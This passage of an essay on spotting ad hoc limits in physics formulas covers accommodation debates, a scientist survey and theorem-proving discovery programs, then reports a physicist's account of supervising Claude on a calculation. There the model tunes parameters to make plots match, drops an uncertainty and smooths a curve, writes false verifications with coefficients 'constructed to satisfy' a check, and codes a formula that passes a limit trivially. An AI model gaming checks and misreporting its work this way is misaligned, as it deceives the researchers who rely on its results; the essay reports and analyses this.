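Replacing the denominator with 1 leaves slow bodies with their Newtonian energy but raises the energy at 0.9c from about mc² to about 6,561mc². Replacing the numerator with 0 leaves bodies with no kinetic energy at any speed. Neither change breaks only the limit, so the formula would pass. The tester can detect the insertion only by deleting ½mv² inside the numerator.

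A tester cannot solve this by averaging over all the ways of writing a law, because there are infinitely many: one can add any expression to a formula and subtract it again. Votsis's total is finite only because he assumes that a theory consists of a finite number of basic claims. Deleting terms only from the shortest version of each formula would protect relativity, since R(v) contains the whole relativistic formula and more. But the rival's version with a visible switch is three symbols longer than its version with the common denominator, so the tester would not use it. A safer procedure is to delete each term of every sum, including sums inside fractions, and to treat a suspicious result as a reason to look for a derivation.

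### Whether fitting a known result is a fault

All these tests are useful only if an inserted limit is worth finding. An author who builds in a limit accommodates a known result, and philosophers disagree about whether accommodation is a fault. Predictivists hold that a result supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it. The extreme version of this view, the null support thesis, is that a result gives no support to a theory built to fit it. Ronald Giere argued for the thesis on the grounds that such a result had no chance of refuting the theory.

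The null support thesis is wrong as a general rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample by Colin Howson, in which someone repeatedly draws a ticket from an urn and puts it back. If a certain fraction of the draws are black, the natural conclusion is that about the same fraction of the tickets are black. The draws support that conclusion well, even though it was inferred from them. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, adds an argument that applies directly to patches. Suppose a theory has predicted many results correctly, and its author modifies it to fit one more while keeping the earlier successes. Under the null support thesis, the modified theory has no support because its author designed it to fit all the results, while the original theory keeps its support despite fitting fewer of them.

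John Worrall's account better explains what an inserted limit lacks. He divides a theory into a core and more specific claims that fix whatever the core leaves open. For example, the core of the wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark fringes that the light forms after passing through two slits. The fringes then support the wave theory with that wavelength only if independent evidence supports the core. By contrast, the planets' occasional backward motion across the sky follows from Copernicus's core claim that the earth and the planets orbit the sun, whereas Ptolemy had to add a circle for each planet to produce it. In these terms, a structural correspondence supports a theory's core, while an inserted one supports only the finished formula, and only if something else supports the core.

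Marc Lange's explanation of why prediction impresses people is close to Votsis's idea. He starts from a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, in which one person watches 99 coin tosses with no apparent pattern and then predicts the hundredth, while another has correctly predicted all 99. Most people would trust the second person's prediction of the hundredth toss more. Lange changes the example so that heads and tails strictly alternate. People would then trust the two almost equally, because anyone can see how the tosses are connected. In his view, successful prediction is a sign that a theory is not an arbitrary conjunction, meaning a set of claims in which support for one lends no support to the others. If so, an examiner who can check the connections directly does not need to know who predicted what.

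### Overfitting and fraud

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that accommodation is risky because data contain random errors. A theory that overfits matches the data more closely than a true theory would, so it also reproduces the errors and predicts new data badly. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is defective only if the method does not guard against overfitting.

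In their example, Penny bases a theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie fits hers to all of it. If nobody knows what the theories are, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit. If both formulas are available, an examiner can compare them directly using AIC. Suppose ten measurements with known errors lie along a straight line. Annie's curve has ten constants and passes through every point, so its misfit is zero and its penalty is 10 nats. Penny's straight line has two constants, so its penalty is 2 nats. Its misfit will be about 4 nats, which makes its total about 4 nats lower than Annie's. After making that comparison, the examiner no longer needs to know who predicted which data.

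The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Lee among the critics of this account. In 2012 he objected that the argument relies on two inequalities between probabilities, and that there is no good reason to believe the second. He also found that the argument has an implication that favors accommodation. Benign overfitting, which *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses, raises a different difficulty, because a machine learning model can fit noisy data exactly and still predict new data well.

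Whether or not these objections succeed, the argument gives little reason to worry about an inserted limit, since an exact limit has no random errors to overfit. The harm is in mistaking the theory's agreement with that limit for evidence in favor of the theory's core.

Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage over prediction, because scientists have less reason to falsify data that they accommodate. Someone who has made a prediction may be tempted to invent or distort results that confirm it, or may see what they expect to see. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced the discovery of N-rays, and more than 40 other French scientists then reported observing them, although the rays did not exist. Someone who has no hypothesis yet can fit one to whatever the data show.

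To show how this affects confidence in a hypothesis H, Dellsén uses a rule by Richard Jeffrey for uncertain data D:

P_new(H) = P(H|D)·P_new(D) + P(H|not D)·P_new(not D).

Suppose H has a probability of 0.8 if the data are accurate and 0.3 if they are not. If accommodated data have a 0.99 probability of being accurate and predicted data 0.95, then H has a probability of 0.795 with accommodated data and 0.775 with predicted data. Accommodation's advantage is small with these numbers, and Dellsén accepts that prediction may have advantages of its own. He thinks his argument matters most in politically disputed fields such as climate science, where researchers adjust models to existing records. The argument hardly matters for an established limit. So many people have confirmed Newton's mechanics for slow bodies that nobody suspects fraud, whether a new theory predicts the limit or accommodates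 it.

### What 492 scientists think

Schindler surveyed 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers of science, all with a doctorate or working towards one. The table combines those who agreed and those who strongly agreed with each feature of an ad hoc hypothesis.

| Question and answer | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Which is better evidence for a theory?** | | | |
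| New phenomena that it correctly predicted | 54.7% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
| Known phenomena that it explains | 11.7% | 21.1% | 12.8% |
| Both count the same | 33.6% | 42.5% | 32.6% |
| **May scientists use ad hoc hypotheses?** | | | |
| Never | 26.2% | 24.6% | 18.6% |
| Under certain circumstances | 54.2% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
| They are nothing to worry about | 19.6% | 12.5% | 19.8% |
| **What identifies an ad hoc hypothesis?** | | | |
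| No independent empirical support | 60.3% | 59.6% | 67.5% |
| Many free parameters | 54.2% | 59.3% | 51.2% |
| Not testable | 50.9% | 48.2% | 44.2% |
| Does not cohere well with what we know | 43.5% | 40.0% | 39.5% |

A narrow majority of natural scientists prefer prediction, while social scientists more often treat both kinds of evidence as equal. Schindler suggests this may be because social systems are too complex to predict reliably, or because social scientists value prediction less than they should.

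The surveyed scientists' most widely accepted sign of an ad hoc hypothesis was a lack of independent support, which an examiner cannot detect by looking at the formula. Counting constants corresponds to their second most popular sign. Votsis's measure comes closest to the least popular sign, a poor fit with existing knowledge, but it concerns how a theory's parts fit each other.

Schindler partly acknowledges the survey's limits. Respondents may be more interested in philosophical questions than most scientists are, and what people say about evidence may differ from how they use it. One historical case goes against the survey's result. In 1818 Augustin-Jean Fresnel's wave theory of light predicted a bright spot in the middle of a disk's shadow, and experiment confirmed it. According to Worrall, the French academy's prize judges paid more attention to Fresnel's explanation of the fringes at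 a straight edge, which physicists had long known about.

Of the people who would allow ad hoc hypotheses under certain circumstances, 281 specified the circumstances. The most common answer among scientists, which 53 gave, was that the hypothesis helps to develop a new theory. Others required that it be testable or only temporary, or that there be no alternative. Sixteen scientists would accept an ad hoc hypothesis if its author openly describes it as one.

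## Programs that check whether a formula follows from stated axioms

Votsis suggested examining the logical relations between a theory's parts. If the parts are equations, a computer can do some of this work. Someone writes the theory as a list of axioms, and a program checks whether a given law follows from them. Between 2021 and 2025, researchers at IBM and several universities published three such programs, and the second and third each dealt with a shortcoming of the one before. The programs were meant to discover and explain laws, but a proof that lists the axioms it uses can also help an examiner who suspects that somebody added one of them only to pass a limit.

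### AI Descartes: fit first, prove afterwards

*AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021) combines symbolic regression with a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. The prover tries to derive each fitted formula from the axioms. If it fails, it measures how far the formula is from the function that the axioms imply, even though nobody has written that function out. The error over a range of conditions is the largest value of |f − f_B|/|f_B| in that range, where f is the fitted formula and f_B is the implied function.

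They tried it on three problems. The first was Kepler's third law, which gives the orbital period p of two bodies from their masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance d between them:

p = √(4π²d³/(G(m₁ + m₂))).

The regression produced nine formulas from three sets of astronomical data, and none could be derived from the axioms. The best formula for the solar system was √(0.1319d³), which leaves out the masses. It is within about 0.5 per cent of the true law for the planets but fails for heavier bodies. For binary stars, the program found √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)), which is within 0.2 per cent of the law over the range of the data. Two other formulas fitted the binary stars better, but they depended on the masses and the distance in the wrong way. The coefficient 0.9967 alone makes the formula underivable, because the axioms give exactly 1. Without the axioms, there would be no more reason to change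 it to 1 than to change the 1.03 fitted in the galaxy formula.

The second problem was the slowing of a moving clock in special relativity, with seven measurements at speeds below 40 metres per second. The program did not find Einstein's formula, but it did find the formula's low-speed limit. One of its candidates was −0.00563v², in parts per 10¹⁵, with v in metres per second. Expanding Einstein's formula for low speeds gives −v²/2c², or −0.00556v² in the same units.

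The third was Irving Langmuir's equation for the amount of gas q that sticks to a surface at pressure p. Here the prover succeeded on both data sets. It could not derive the fitted numbers, so Cornelio and colleagues replaced them with unknown constants and asked whether any values would make the formula follow from the axioms. For isobutane, the provable formula fits worst. It misses one measurement by 51 per cent, while the largest errors of the other six formulas are between 5 and 14 per cent.

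Cornelio and colleagues also checked five conditions separately from the proof. Three are limits: q must be zero at zero pressure, must start to rise there at a finite rate, and must approach a finite value at very high pressure. The other two require q to be positive and never to fall as the pressure rises. In some runs they encouraged the first limit by adding an artificial data point close to zero. One of these runs, for methane, gave

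q = (112p² − p)/(p² + 10.4p − 9.66),

which meets three of the five conditions. Working through them shows that it meets all three limits and fails the other two. The denominator is zero at a pressure of about 0.86, so the formula predicts an infinite amount of gas there, below the lowest pressure in the data.

Two formulas for isobutane met all five conditions and have the form of Langmuir's equation for a surface with two kinds of site, but the prover ran out of time on both. A timeout is therefore not evidence that a formula cannot be derived from the axioms.

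### A law as a sum of axioms

AI-Hilbert, the next program, restricts the theory to polynomials, which turns derivation into algebra. Each axiom becomes a polynomial set equal to zero: p₁ = 0, p₂ = 0, and so on up to pₖ = 0. A law q = 0 follows from them if there are polynomials α₁, …, αₖ such that

q = α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + αₖpₖ.

Whenever the axioms hold, every term on the right is zero, so q is zero too. The list of multipliers α is a certificate that anyone can check by multiplying out, without trusting the program that found it. An axiom whose multiplier is zero was not used in that proof.

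Kepler's third law for circular orbits needs five axioms. In the table, d₁ and d₂ are the distances of the two bodies from their common centre of mass, ω is the rate of revolution, and F_g and F_c are the gravitational and centrifugal forces. A suitable unit for p removes the factor 2π.

| Axiom | Subject | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| (d₁ + d₂)²F_g − Gm₁m₂ = 0 | Gravity | −p² |
| F_c − m₂d₂ω² = 0 | Centrifugal force | p²(d₁ + d₂)² |
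| F_g − F_c = 0 | Balance of forces | p²(d₁ + d₂)² |
| ωp − 1 = 0 | Period | m₂d₂(ωp + 1)(d₁ + d₂)² |
| m₁d₁ − m₂d₂ = 0 | Centre of mass | −d₂² |

Multiplying each axiom by its multiplier and adding the results gives

Gm₁m₂p² − m₁d₁d₂² − m₂d₁²d₂ − 2m₂d₁d₂² = 0.

For bodies with mass, the centre-of-mass axiom turns this into the familiar G(m₁ + m₂)p² = (d₁ + d₂)³. The certificate comes from *AI Noether* (Srivastava, Dash and colleagues, 2025), with one correction. The paper prints the third multiplier with a minus sign, so the forces don't cancel. The AI-Hilbert paper has a sign error in the same place. Both errors are easy to find because a certificate is easy to check.

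Ablation now means removing an axiom and checking whether q still follows from the rest. Kepler's law no longer follows if any one of the five axioms is removed. Removing the gravity axiom, for example, leaves four axioms that don't contain G. These four hold for every value of G, but Kepler's law holds for only one, so it cannot follow from them.

Removing the centre-of-mass axiom has a milder effect. The first four rows of the table still add up to

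m₂(Gm₁p² − d₂(d₁ + d₂)²) = 0,

which relates the period to the distances but needs d₂ as well as the total distance. To see that Kepler's law itself is lost, set G, p, ω, d₁, d₂, m₂ and both forces to 1, and m₁ to 4. The four remaining axioms hold, but G(m₁ + m₂)p² is 5 and (d₁ + d₂)³ is 8.

The second question of the ablation test, whether anything else fails, takes one such check for each of the theory's other laws.

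### AI-Hilbert: searching for the law and its certificate together

AI Descartes generated formulas without using the axioms, so it could produce nine candidates for Kepler's law and find none of them derivable. Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*, combined generating formulas with checking them against the axioms. AI-Hilbert searches for a polynomial law that fits the data closely and is also close to some combination of the axioms. It measures this second closeness by subtracting the best combination from the law and taking the size of the remaining coefficients. If nothing remains, the multipliers in that combination form a certificate that the law follows from the axioms. The program also accepts axioms that are inequalities, though these need a more elaborate certificate.

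In one experiment, Cory-Wright and colleagues added a wrong axiom, p²m₁ = 0.1319(d₁ + d₂)³, to the five axioms for Kepler's law. AI Descartes had found this formula for planets outside the solar system. They gave the program measurements of four binary stars and let it use at most five of the six axioms. It returned Kepler's law with a certificate that does not use the wrong axiom. The limit is needed because every formula follows from axioms that contradict each other, which makes a certificate based on them worthless.

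The program could reject the wrong formula only because the binary stars contradicted it, so this method would not detect an inserted limit.

Cory-Wright and colleagues also tried to measure how much data an axiom is worth. They removed axioms and counted how many error-free data points the program then needed to find Kepler's law. It needed 46 without the centre-of-mass axiom and 71 without any axioms, so they value the centre-of-mass axiom at 46 data points. That figure is doubtful because, as shown above, the other four axioms imply a form of the law without any data. This form differs from Kepler's law only by a multiple of the missing axiom, a difference that their scoring ignored. The 46 probably reflects the search settings, which weighted small coefficients nine times as heavily as agreement with the axioms.

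In a comparison on 17 laws, AI-Hilbert recovered all 17. The best of four programs working from data alone was AI Descartes with its prover switched off, which recovered 12, most of them only up to the values of constants. The comparison favored AI-Hilbert, which had axioms that imply each law and in most cases needed no data. The result is therefore better evidence that its algebra works than that it can discover laws. The regression part of AI Descartes had earlier recovered 49 of 81 textbook laws from ten slightly noisy data points each, which is a harder test of discovery, though not of proof.

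### AI-Noether: finding the missing axiom

If the axioms do not imply a law, AI-Hilbert can report what is left over but does not propose a new axiom. AI-Noether takes a list of axioms and a law q that they do not imply, and looks for one more polynomial axiom that would make q follow.

The program first finds the set of points where the known axioms and q all hold. It splits this set into pieces that cannot be split further, just as the solutions of xy = 0 split into those with x = 0 and those with y = 0. Each piece has its own defining equations. The program adds these to the known axioms one at a time, eliminates the variables that are not in q, and tests whether q now follows.

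When Srivastava and colleagues removed the gravity axiom from the Kepler problem, the set split into four pieces. In three of them, a mass and the forces are zero. The fourth contains the inverse-square law, F_g(d₁ + d₂)² = Gm₁m₂, which AI-Noether returned as its only suggestion. It had recovered this law from Kepler's law and the mechanics of circular orbits.

The program can suggest more than one candidate for a missing axiom. With the axiom ωp = 1 missing, it suggested both that equation and ωp = −1, which gives the orbit a negative period. In the table of multipliers, the term containing ωp − 1 also has the factor ωp + 1. Setting either factor to zero makes the term vanish, so Kepler's law follows from either equation.

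AI-Noether can also help find a false axiom. The usual derivation of time dilation uses a clock in which light bounces between two mirrors, and one of its axioms is that light has the same speed when the mirrors move. Srivastava and colleagues replaced this axiom with the Newtonian assumption that the light gains the speed of its source. The axioms and the time-dilation law then had no common solution. They removed the axioms one by one, and solutions appeared only when the Newtonian one was removed. The program then made six suggestions, including the correct axiom.

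| Test of AI-Noether | Recovered |
|---|---|
| One axiom removed, eight problems | 45 of 47 |
| Two or three axioms removed, six problems | 37 of 100 |

A longer list in the same paper includes a ninth problem and reports 53 successes in 55 tests on single axioms, with the same two failures. Both failures concern the Hall effect, the voltage that a magnetic field produces across a conductor carrying a current. The program missed the axioms that define the conductor's volume and its electron density. AI-Hilbert's version of the Hall law contains neither quantity and follows without these axioms. If Srivastava and colleagues used the same version, no necessary axiom was missing, and the two apparent failures are correct results.

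The recovered axiom does not always show how many axioms were missing. When the force balance and period axioms were removed from the Kepler problem, AI-Noether returned the candidate axiom F_g·p² = m₂d₂. It returned the same equation, which combines all three axioms, when the centrifugal force axiom was also removed.

### The certificate of an inserted limit

None of the three papers discusses limits that somebody inserted, so the analysis in this part is the author's own, and it rests on algebra done by hand, not on runs of the programs. It uses the kinetic-energy formula with a switch. Let E stand for its Newtonian piece, G for the energy it gives to fast bodies (no longer the gravitational constant), and w for (v/v₀)⁴. A slow body is one for which w = 0. The Newtonian limit, T − ½mv² = 0, then has this certificate:

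| Axiom | Subject | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| E − ½mv² = 0 | Newtonian piece | 1 |
| s(1 + w) − 1 = 0 | Switch | E − G |
| T − sE − (1 − s)G = 0 | Blend of the two laws | 1 |
| w = 0 | Slow body | −s(E − G) |
| G − mc² = 0 | Law for fast bodies | 0 |

The certificate is suspicious for two reasons. Newton's law is itself an axiom with multiplier 1, so the proof does little more than restate it. The law for fast bodies, the theory's only new claim, has multiplier zero, so the limit follows without it.

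In relativity neither core axiom contains Newton's expression. With k for 1/c², the axioms are γ²(1 − kv²) − 1 = 0 and kT − (γ − 1)m = 0. If R is the polynomial kT² + 2mT − v²(kT + m)², then

kR = m²·[γ²(1 − kv²) − 1] + (1 − kv²)(kT + m + γm)·[kT − (γ − 1)m].

Since k is not zero in relativity, R must be zero. Setting k to zero in R = 0 then gives 2mT = m²v², which is Newton's law. The proof uses both axioms.

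The examiner has to cancel the factor k before taking the limit. If the examiner instead adds k = 0 to the axioms at the start, T disappears from the second axiom, where it appears only as kT. The program would then find that nothing follows about T and wrongly report that relativity has no Newtonian limit, while the switched formula would pass the same check.

AI-Noether's suggestions could show how much an author had to add. If the Newtonian piece is removed from the switched formula, the remaining axioms reduce to s = 1 and T = E for a slow body, so the axiom needed to restore the limit is E = ½mv². The author therefore had to supply the whole of Newton's law. If relativity's formula for γ is removed instead, the axiom needed to restore R = 0 for a body with mass is that same formula, which is useful well beyond the energy of slow bodies.

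However, the second answer depends on starting from the full energy law. Newton's limit alone does not determine γ, because many formulas have the same limit. A program that adds as little as possible to explain a limit is likely to propose the old law or something close to it. Srivastava and colleagues exclude the trivial case in which the new axiom is the law to be explained, but their rule does not exclude E = ½mv², because it uses E instead of T.

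An author can also disguise the old law. Replacing the first axiom in the table with

(E − ½mv²) + (G − mc²) = 0

leaves the theory's content unchanged, but the law for fast bodies now has the multiplier −1, and removing it really does destroy the limit. The certificate looks respectable only because the author has cut the same theory into different axioms. It helps to remove the disguised axiom and ask what is missing. Given G = mc², the algebra returns E = ½mv² again.

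A milder case occurs in the AI-Hilbert paper. Cory-Wright and colleagues derive the speed u of a fluid at distance r from the centre of a pipe of radius R and length L:

u = Δp(R² − r²)/(4Lμ),

where Δp is the pressure difference along the pipe and μ the fluid's viscosity. One of their axioms is u = c₀ + c₂r², which already makes the speed a quadratic function of r. The other axioms only fix the two constants. They state the assumption openly, and a physicist can derive the quadratic form by solving the equation for the flow. In their certificate this axiom has the multiplier 4rLμ, so an examiner who looked only for multipliers of 1 would miss it.

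Taking an established law as an axiom is sometimes harmless. AI-Hilbert's derivation of the power that two orbiting masses radiate as gravitational waves uses Kepler's third law in this way. The derivation is fair, but the same axioms could not count as an explanation of Kepler's law, because they already include it.

### What a certificate cannot settle

Many theories cannot be written as polynomials. Cory-Wright and colleagues list derivatives, integrals and limits as hard to express this way, and they sometimes supplied the value of an integral as an axiom. The examiner could enter Planck's law as U(1 − x) = εx, where x stands for exp(−ε/kT), but this equation does not include how x depends on temperature. The examiner would also have to specify that x approaches 1 as the temperature rises, and how fast. As in the relativistic example, someone has to work out part of the limit before running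 the program.

The absence of a certificate is, by itself, weak evidence that a law does not follow from the axioms. For real numbers, x² + y² = 0 implies x = 0, yet no polynomial multiple of x² + y² equals x. AI-Hilbert also searches only for multipliers up to a chosen degree, so it can miss certificates that need a higher degree. A counterexample, like the one with m₁ = 4 above, is much better evidence.

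A law can have several certificates. In their proofs of Kepler's law, Cory-Wright and colleagues multiply the centre-of-mass axiom by −d₂²p²ω², while Srivastava and colleagues multiply it by −d₂². One can even give an unused axiom a non-zero multiplier, because adding p₂ to the multiplier of p₁ and subtracting p₁ from the multiplier of p₂ changes the sum by p₂p₁ − p₁p₂, which is zero. A non-zero multiplier therefore does not prove that the law needs the axiom, but removing the axiom and testing again shows whether it does.

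But removing axioms one at a time can also miss an inserted limit. If a theory already implies its limit and the author, not having noticed, inserts it too, the limit follows by two routes and may still follow whichever single axiom is removed. The examiner would then have to remove axioms in groups. Five axioms have 20 groups of two or three, and ten axioms have 165.

The time and memory needed for each test vary enormously. AI-Noether took about 11 seconds per test on its slowest problem with a single missing axiom. AI-Hilbert's gravitational-wave derivation required a machine with 640 gigabytes of memory and about four hours to write out the equations, although solving them took less than seven seconds. AI-Hilbert could not handle problems with more than 15 variables when the certificates had a degree of 20 or more. Cornelio and colleagues note that few scientific theories exist as machine-readable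 axioms, which also limits what these programs can test.

A certificate does not show whether an axiom is reasonable to assume. Srivastava and colleagues illustrate this with the law b²x² = az², which follows from x² = ay² and z = by. They list six pairs of axioms that imply the law, and in each pair both axioms are needed. One pair is a = 0 and b = 0. The algebra is the same whether a is the mass of a pendulum or a temperature in degrees Celsius, but they remark that a = 0 is of little interest in the first case and may mean something in the second.

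## AI systems as authors: a limit that held trivially, and an agent scored by description length

The programs in the previous section check a derivation after someone has written it as axioms. A language model that does theoretical physics writes the derivation, the computer code and often the report on whether the checks succeeded. In March 2026 Matthew Schwartz, a particle physicist at Harvard, described supervising Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation. At one point the model's code passed a required limit only because the formula already contained the answer as a factor.

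### The edge at C = 3/4

When an electron and a positron annihilate at high energy, they can produce a quark and an antiquark, which may radiate gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Each quark, antiquark or gluon turns into a spray of particles called a jet. The C-parameter is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the shape of the whole event. It is 0 if two jets fly apart back to back and 1 if particles fly out equally in all directions. With only three particles, C cannot exceed 3/4, which it reaches when the three have equal energy and are 120 degrees apart. For C to be higher, a fourth particle has to leave the plane of the other three.

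Physicists calculate the distribution of C as a series in powers of α_s, the strength of the strong force, which is about 0.118 here. The first term covers three-particle events, so it drops from a finite height to zero at C = 3/4. The second term covers four-particle events. Just above the edge it grows like ln²c, where c = (8/3)(C − 3/4), and it becomes infinite at the edge. *Sudakov Shoulder Resummation for Thrust and Heavy Jet Mass* (Bhattacharya, Schwartz and Zhang, 2022) explains that such an edge, called a Sudakov shoulder, can appear when the allowed range of a quantity grows from one term of the series to the next.

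The remedy is resummation, which adds up the largest logarithms from all the terms of the series and gives a finite result. Stefano Catani and Bryan Webber did this for the largest set of logarithms in 1997. The new calculation was to include the next set as well, an accuracy that physicists call NLL, for next-to-leading logarithmic. Schwartz (2026), in *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory*, gives the height of the distribution above the edge as

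(α_s/2π)·A·(1 − R(c)) + a remainder,

where (α_s/2π)·A is the height of the first term just below the edge. R combines a hard function for the original collision, jet functions for the three jets, and a soft function for low-energy radiation. Each has its own energy scale. Setting the three scales equal switches the resummation off, and the formula must then reproduce the logarithms of the ordinary series. This is the limit that any resummed formula has to pass.

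### More than 110 drafts

Schwartz chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, the kind he would give a second-year graduate student. He communicated with Claude only through text prompts, and did not edit its files or paste in his own calculations. When he asked the leading models for the whole paper in a single prompt, all of them failed, so he had Claude work through a plan of 102 tasks. The project took two weeks and more than 110 drafts. He estimates he would have needed three to five months without AI.

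After three days Claude had a 20-page draft with professional-looking equations and plots that matched expectations. Schwartz read it and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. When he questioned a term containing ln 3, Claude admitted to "just masking the problem". In one plot it left out one of the three kinds of uncertainty he had asked for, because it considered that kind too large, and then altered the curve to make it smoother.

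Claude also produced false verifications. Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas agreed with the ordinary series, and it repeatedly wrote documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. In one document, it justified the coefficients as "constructed to satisfy" a consistency condition.

This is one physicist's account of one project, and he does not count the errors, so it can't show how often they happen. It appears on the website of the company that makes the model, but he had little reason to invent faults in a model whose work he was praising.

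### A product that contains the answer

The trivial limit appeared when Claude had to turn the resummed formula into code. It replaced the formula with a simpler one that it knew from other examples:

NLL = Singular × Sudakov.

"Singular" is the logarithmic part of the ordinary series, and "Sudakov" is a factor that suppresses it near the edge. When the three scales are equal, the Sudakov factor is 1, so the product of the two is Singular. After hours of debugging, Claude conceded that the formula "trivially gives NLL = Singular when Sudakov = 1" and was not the actual physics.

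The following analysis of the product is the author's own. It keeps only the largest logarithm at each order, and it assumes that Claude's second factor was the exponential from the correct formula, because Schwartz's account does not specify it. Let

x = (α_s/2π)·K·ln²c,

where K = 17/3 is the sum of the colour charges of two quark jets and one gluon jet. As multiples of the height just below the edge, the ordinary series gives x, the correct resummed formula gives 1 − e⁻ˣ, and the product gives x·e⁻ˣ. The last column of the table replaces the second factor with eˣ, which is absurd, since it makes the infinity at the edge worse.

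| C | Ordinary series, x | Correct, 1 − e⁻ˣ | Product, x·e⁻ˣ | Wrong factor, x·eˣ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7875 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| 0.7538 | 2.26 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 21.6 |
| 0.7504 | 5.08 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 815 |

Description length does not distinguish the product from the correct formula. Each has five symbols of four kinds, if subtraction and negation count as the same symbol, so each takes 5 ln 4, or 6.9 nats. Counting constants does not distinguish them either, because both formulas use only α_s and K, which the theory already contains.

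Removing a factor is no more informative. The limit still holds without the second factor, because the product is then x. Removing the first makes the limit fail, but the predictions at every other value of C fail too. Under the rule used for the kinetic-energy formula, a term that affects so much else is not suspect, so the first factor passes even though it is the old result copied into the new formula.

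Substitution is a form of ablation that does expose the problem. The tester replaces a factor with a wrong one that also becomes 1 when the scales are equal, and checks whether the formula still passes the limit. With eˣ in place of e⁻ˣ, the product still reduces to x when the scales are equal, but its prediction at C = 0.7504 is more than 25,000 times larger. Any other factor that becomes 1 would pass too. The limit check therefore did not test the Sudakov factor, which was the only new part of the formula.

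The same substitution in the correct formula breaks the limit. With the scales equal, R reduces to the start of its expansion, 1 − x, so 1 − R is x. Replacing e⁻ˣ with eˣ gives −x, and replacing it with e⁻²ˣ gives 2x. The check still tests only the first logarithm in R, so 1/(1 + x), which also begins with 1 − x, would pass.

Two other checks would have shown that the product was wrong. The first is to approach the edge from above, where x grows without limit. The correct formula then tends to 1 and joins the distribution below the edge, while the product tends to zero and leaves the gap that resummation was supposed to close. The second is to compare the next term of the series, which is −x²/2 in the correct formula and −x² in the product. This is hard to do numerically because, according to Schwartz, existing calculations to that order are imprecise near the edge, where very few simulated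 events fall.

### The checks that found errors

The most serious error was in the central formula, from which everything else followed. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system, and Schwartz needed hours to work this out. He then had Claude derive a new jet function from first principles. He writes that Claude could not have found the error alone because it had convinced itself that the formula was right.

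Agreement with known results had not exposed this error. Schwartz (2025) has put online a draft dated 22 December 2025, *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder in e+e− Annihilation*, which names Claude as second author. Its central formula appears to use the ordinary jet functions, but its coefficients for ln²c and ln c match those in the final paper after allowing for a different definition of c. Catani and Webber had published those coefficients in 1997, so Claude had the target answer in advance.

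Schwartz therefore took Claude through the field's standard cross-checks one at a time, including agreement with the ordinary series and independence of the energy scales. Each check revealed bugs in the equations or the code. So the limit that the product passed automatically exposed errors when Claude applied it to formulas that could fail.

Physicists choose the scales for convenience, so the complete prediction must not depend on them, which provides a useful check. Three numbers called anomalous dimensions describe how quickly the hard, jet and soft functions change with the scale, and their effects must cancel. The check is informative only if the three numbers are calculated separately.

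In the December draft they probably did not. The draft's consistency condition requires the hard, jet and soft numbers to add up to zero. The draft reports a direct calculation of the soft number as 12C_F + 2β₀, where C_F is the colour charge of a quark and β₀ describes how α_s changes with energy, and calls its agreement with the condition a nontrivial check. In the final paper, the hard number and the total for three ordinary jets are each −6C_F − β₀, apart from a term with ln 3. These two expressions add up to −12C_F − 2β₀, which the draft's soft number cancels exactly, as the condition requires.

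It also cannot be right, because a first-order soft calculation involves one low-energy gluon and its only colour factor is K, so β₀ cannot appear. The final paper has 2K ln 3 for the soft number and a condition with different signs. This reconstruction is the author's own, and the two versions may define some quantities differently, but that would not explain the β₀. Claude seems to have worked out the number it needed and then presented it as the result of an integral.

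The draft also relied on its remainder to reach a required result. Its main formula contained −R where the final one has 1 − R. Above the edge, the height should be zero, and R is 1 in the simplest approximation. There 1 − R gives zero, while −R gives a negative height that the remainder had to correct. One could call the draft's version an inserted correspondence, although moving a constant from the remainder into the main formula is a legitimate rearrangement, and both versions can give the same numbers.

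Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations, and GPT solved the hardest integral. Agreement among the three models was a good sign, but he found a few terms that all three had missed.

A small discrepancy remains in the final paper. It expands R as 1 − 2x plus smaller terms and describes this as a consistency check that reproduces the known logarithms, but its next step assumes 1 − x. The x term is correct, since it agrees with Catani and Webber and follows from the paper's resummed formula at constant α_s. The factor of 2 therefore seems to be an error in the written expansion, not in the results. It is easy to miss because the final line is the expected result.

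On another point the final paper is more careful than the draft. The second-order parts of the distribution do not quite meet at C = 3/4. The draft's table of contents lists an optional procedure for enforcing exact continuity there. The final paper leaves the jump in place and reports that it is well within the theoretical uncertainty.

### An agent that grades its own discoveries

Schwartz could find the errors because he knew the subject. A program that proposes hundreds of relations needs a check that takes less expert time. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) suggest that measuring compression or complexity might help people recognise machine discoveries they cannot interpret. Mao and Zou (2026) tried this in an October preprint, *Minimum Description Length Unsupervisedly Separates Law-Grade from Statistical-Grade Knowledge*, by scoring the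 252 relations that their science agent had accepted.

The agent, which is not a language model, reads public archives of planetary positions, spectral lines, crystals, climate records and other data, and proposes formulas that connect the quantities in them. It accepts a formula that predicts data not used in the fit more accurately than a standard method does. Typically the formula must also have an R² of at least 0.5, meaning that it accounts for at least half the variation.

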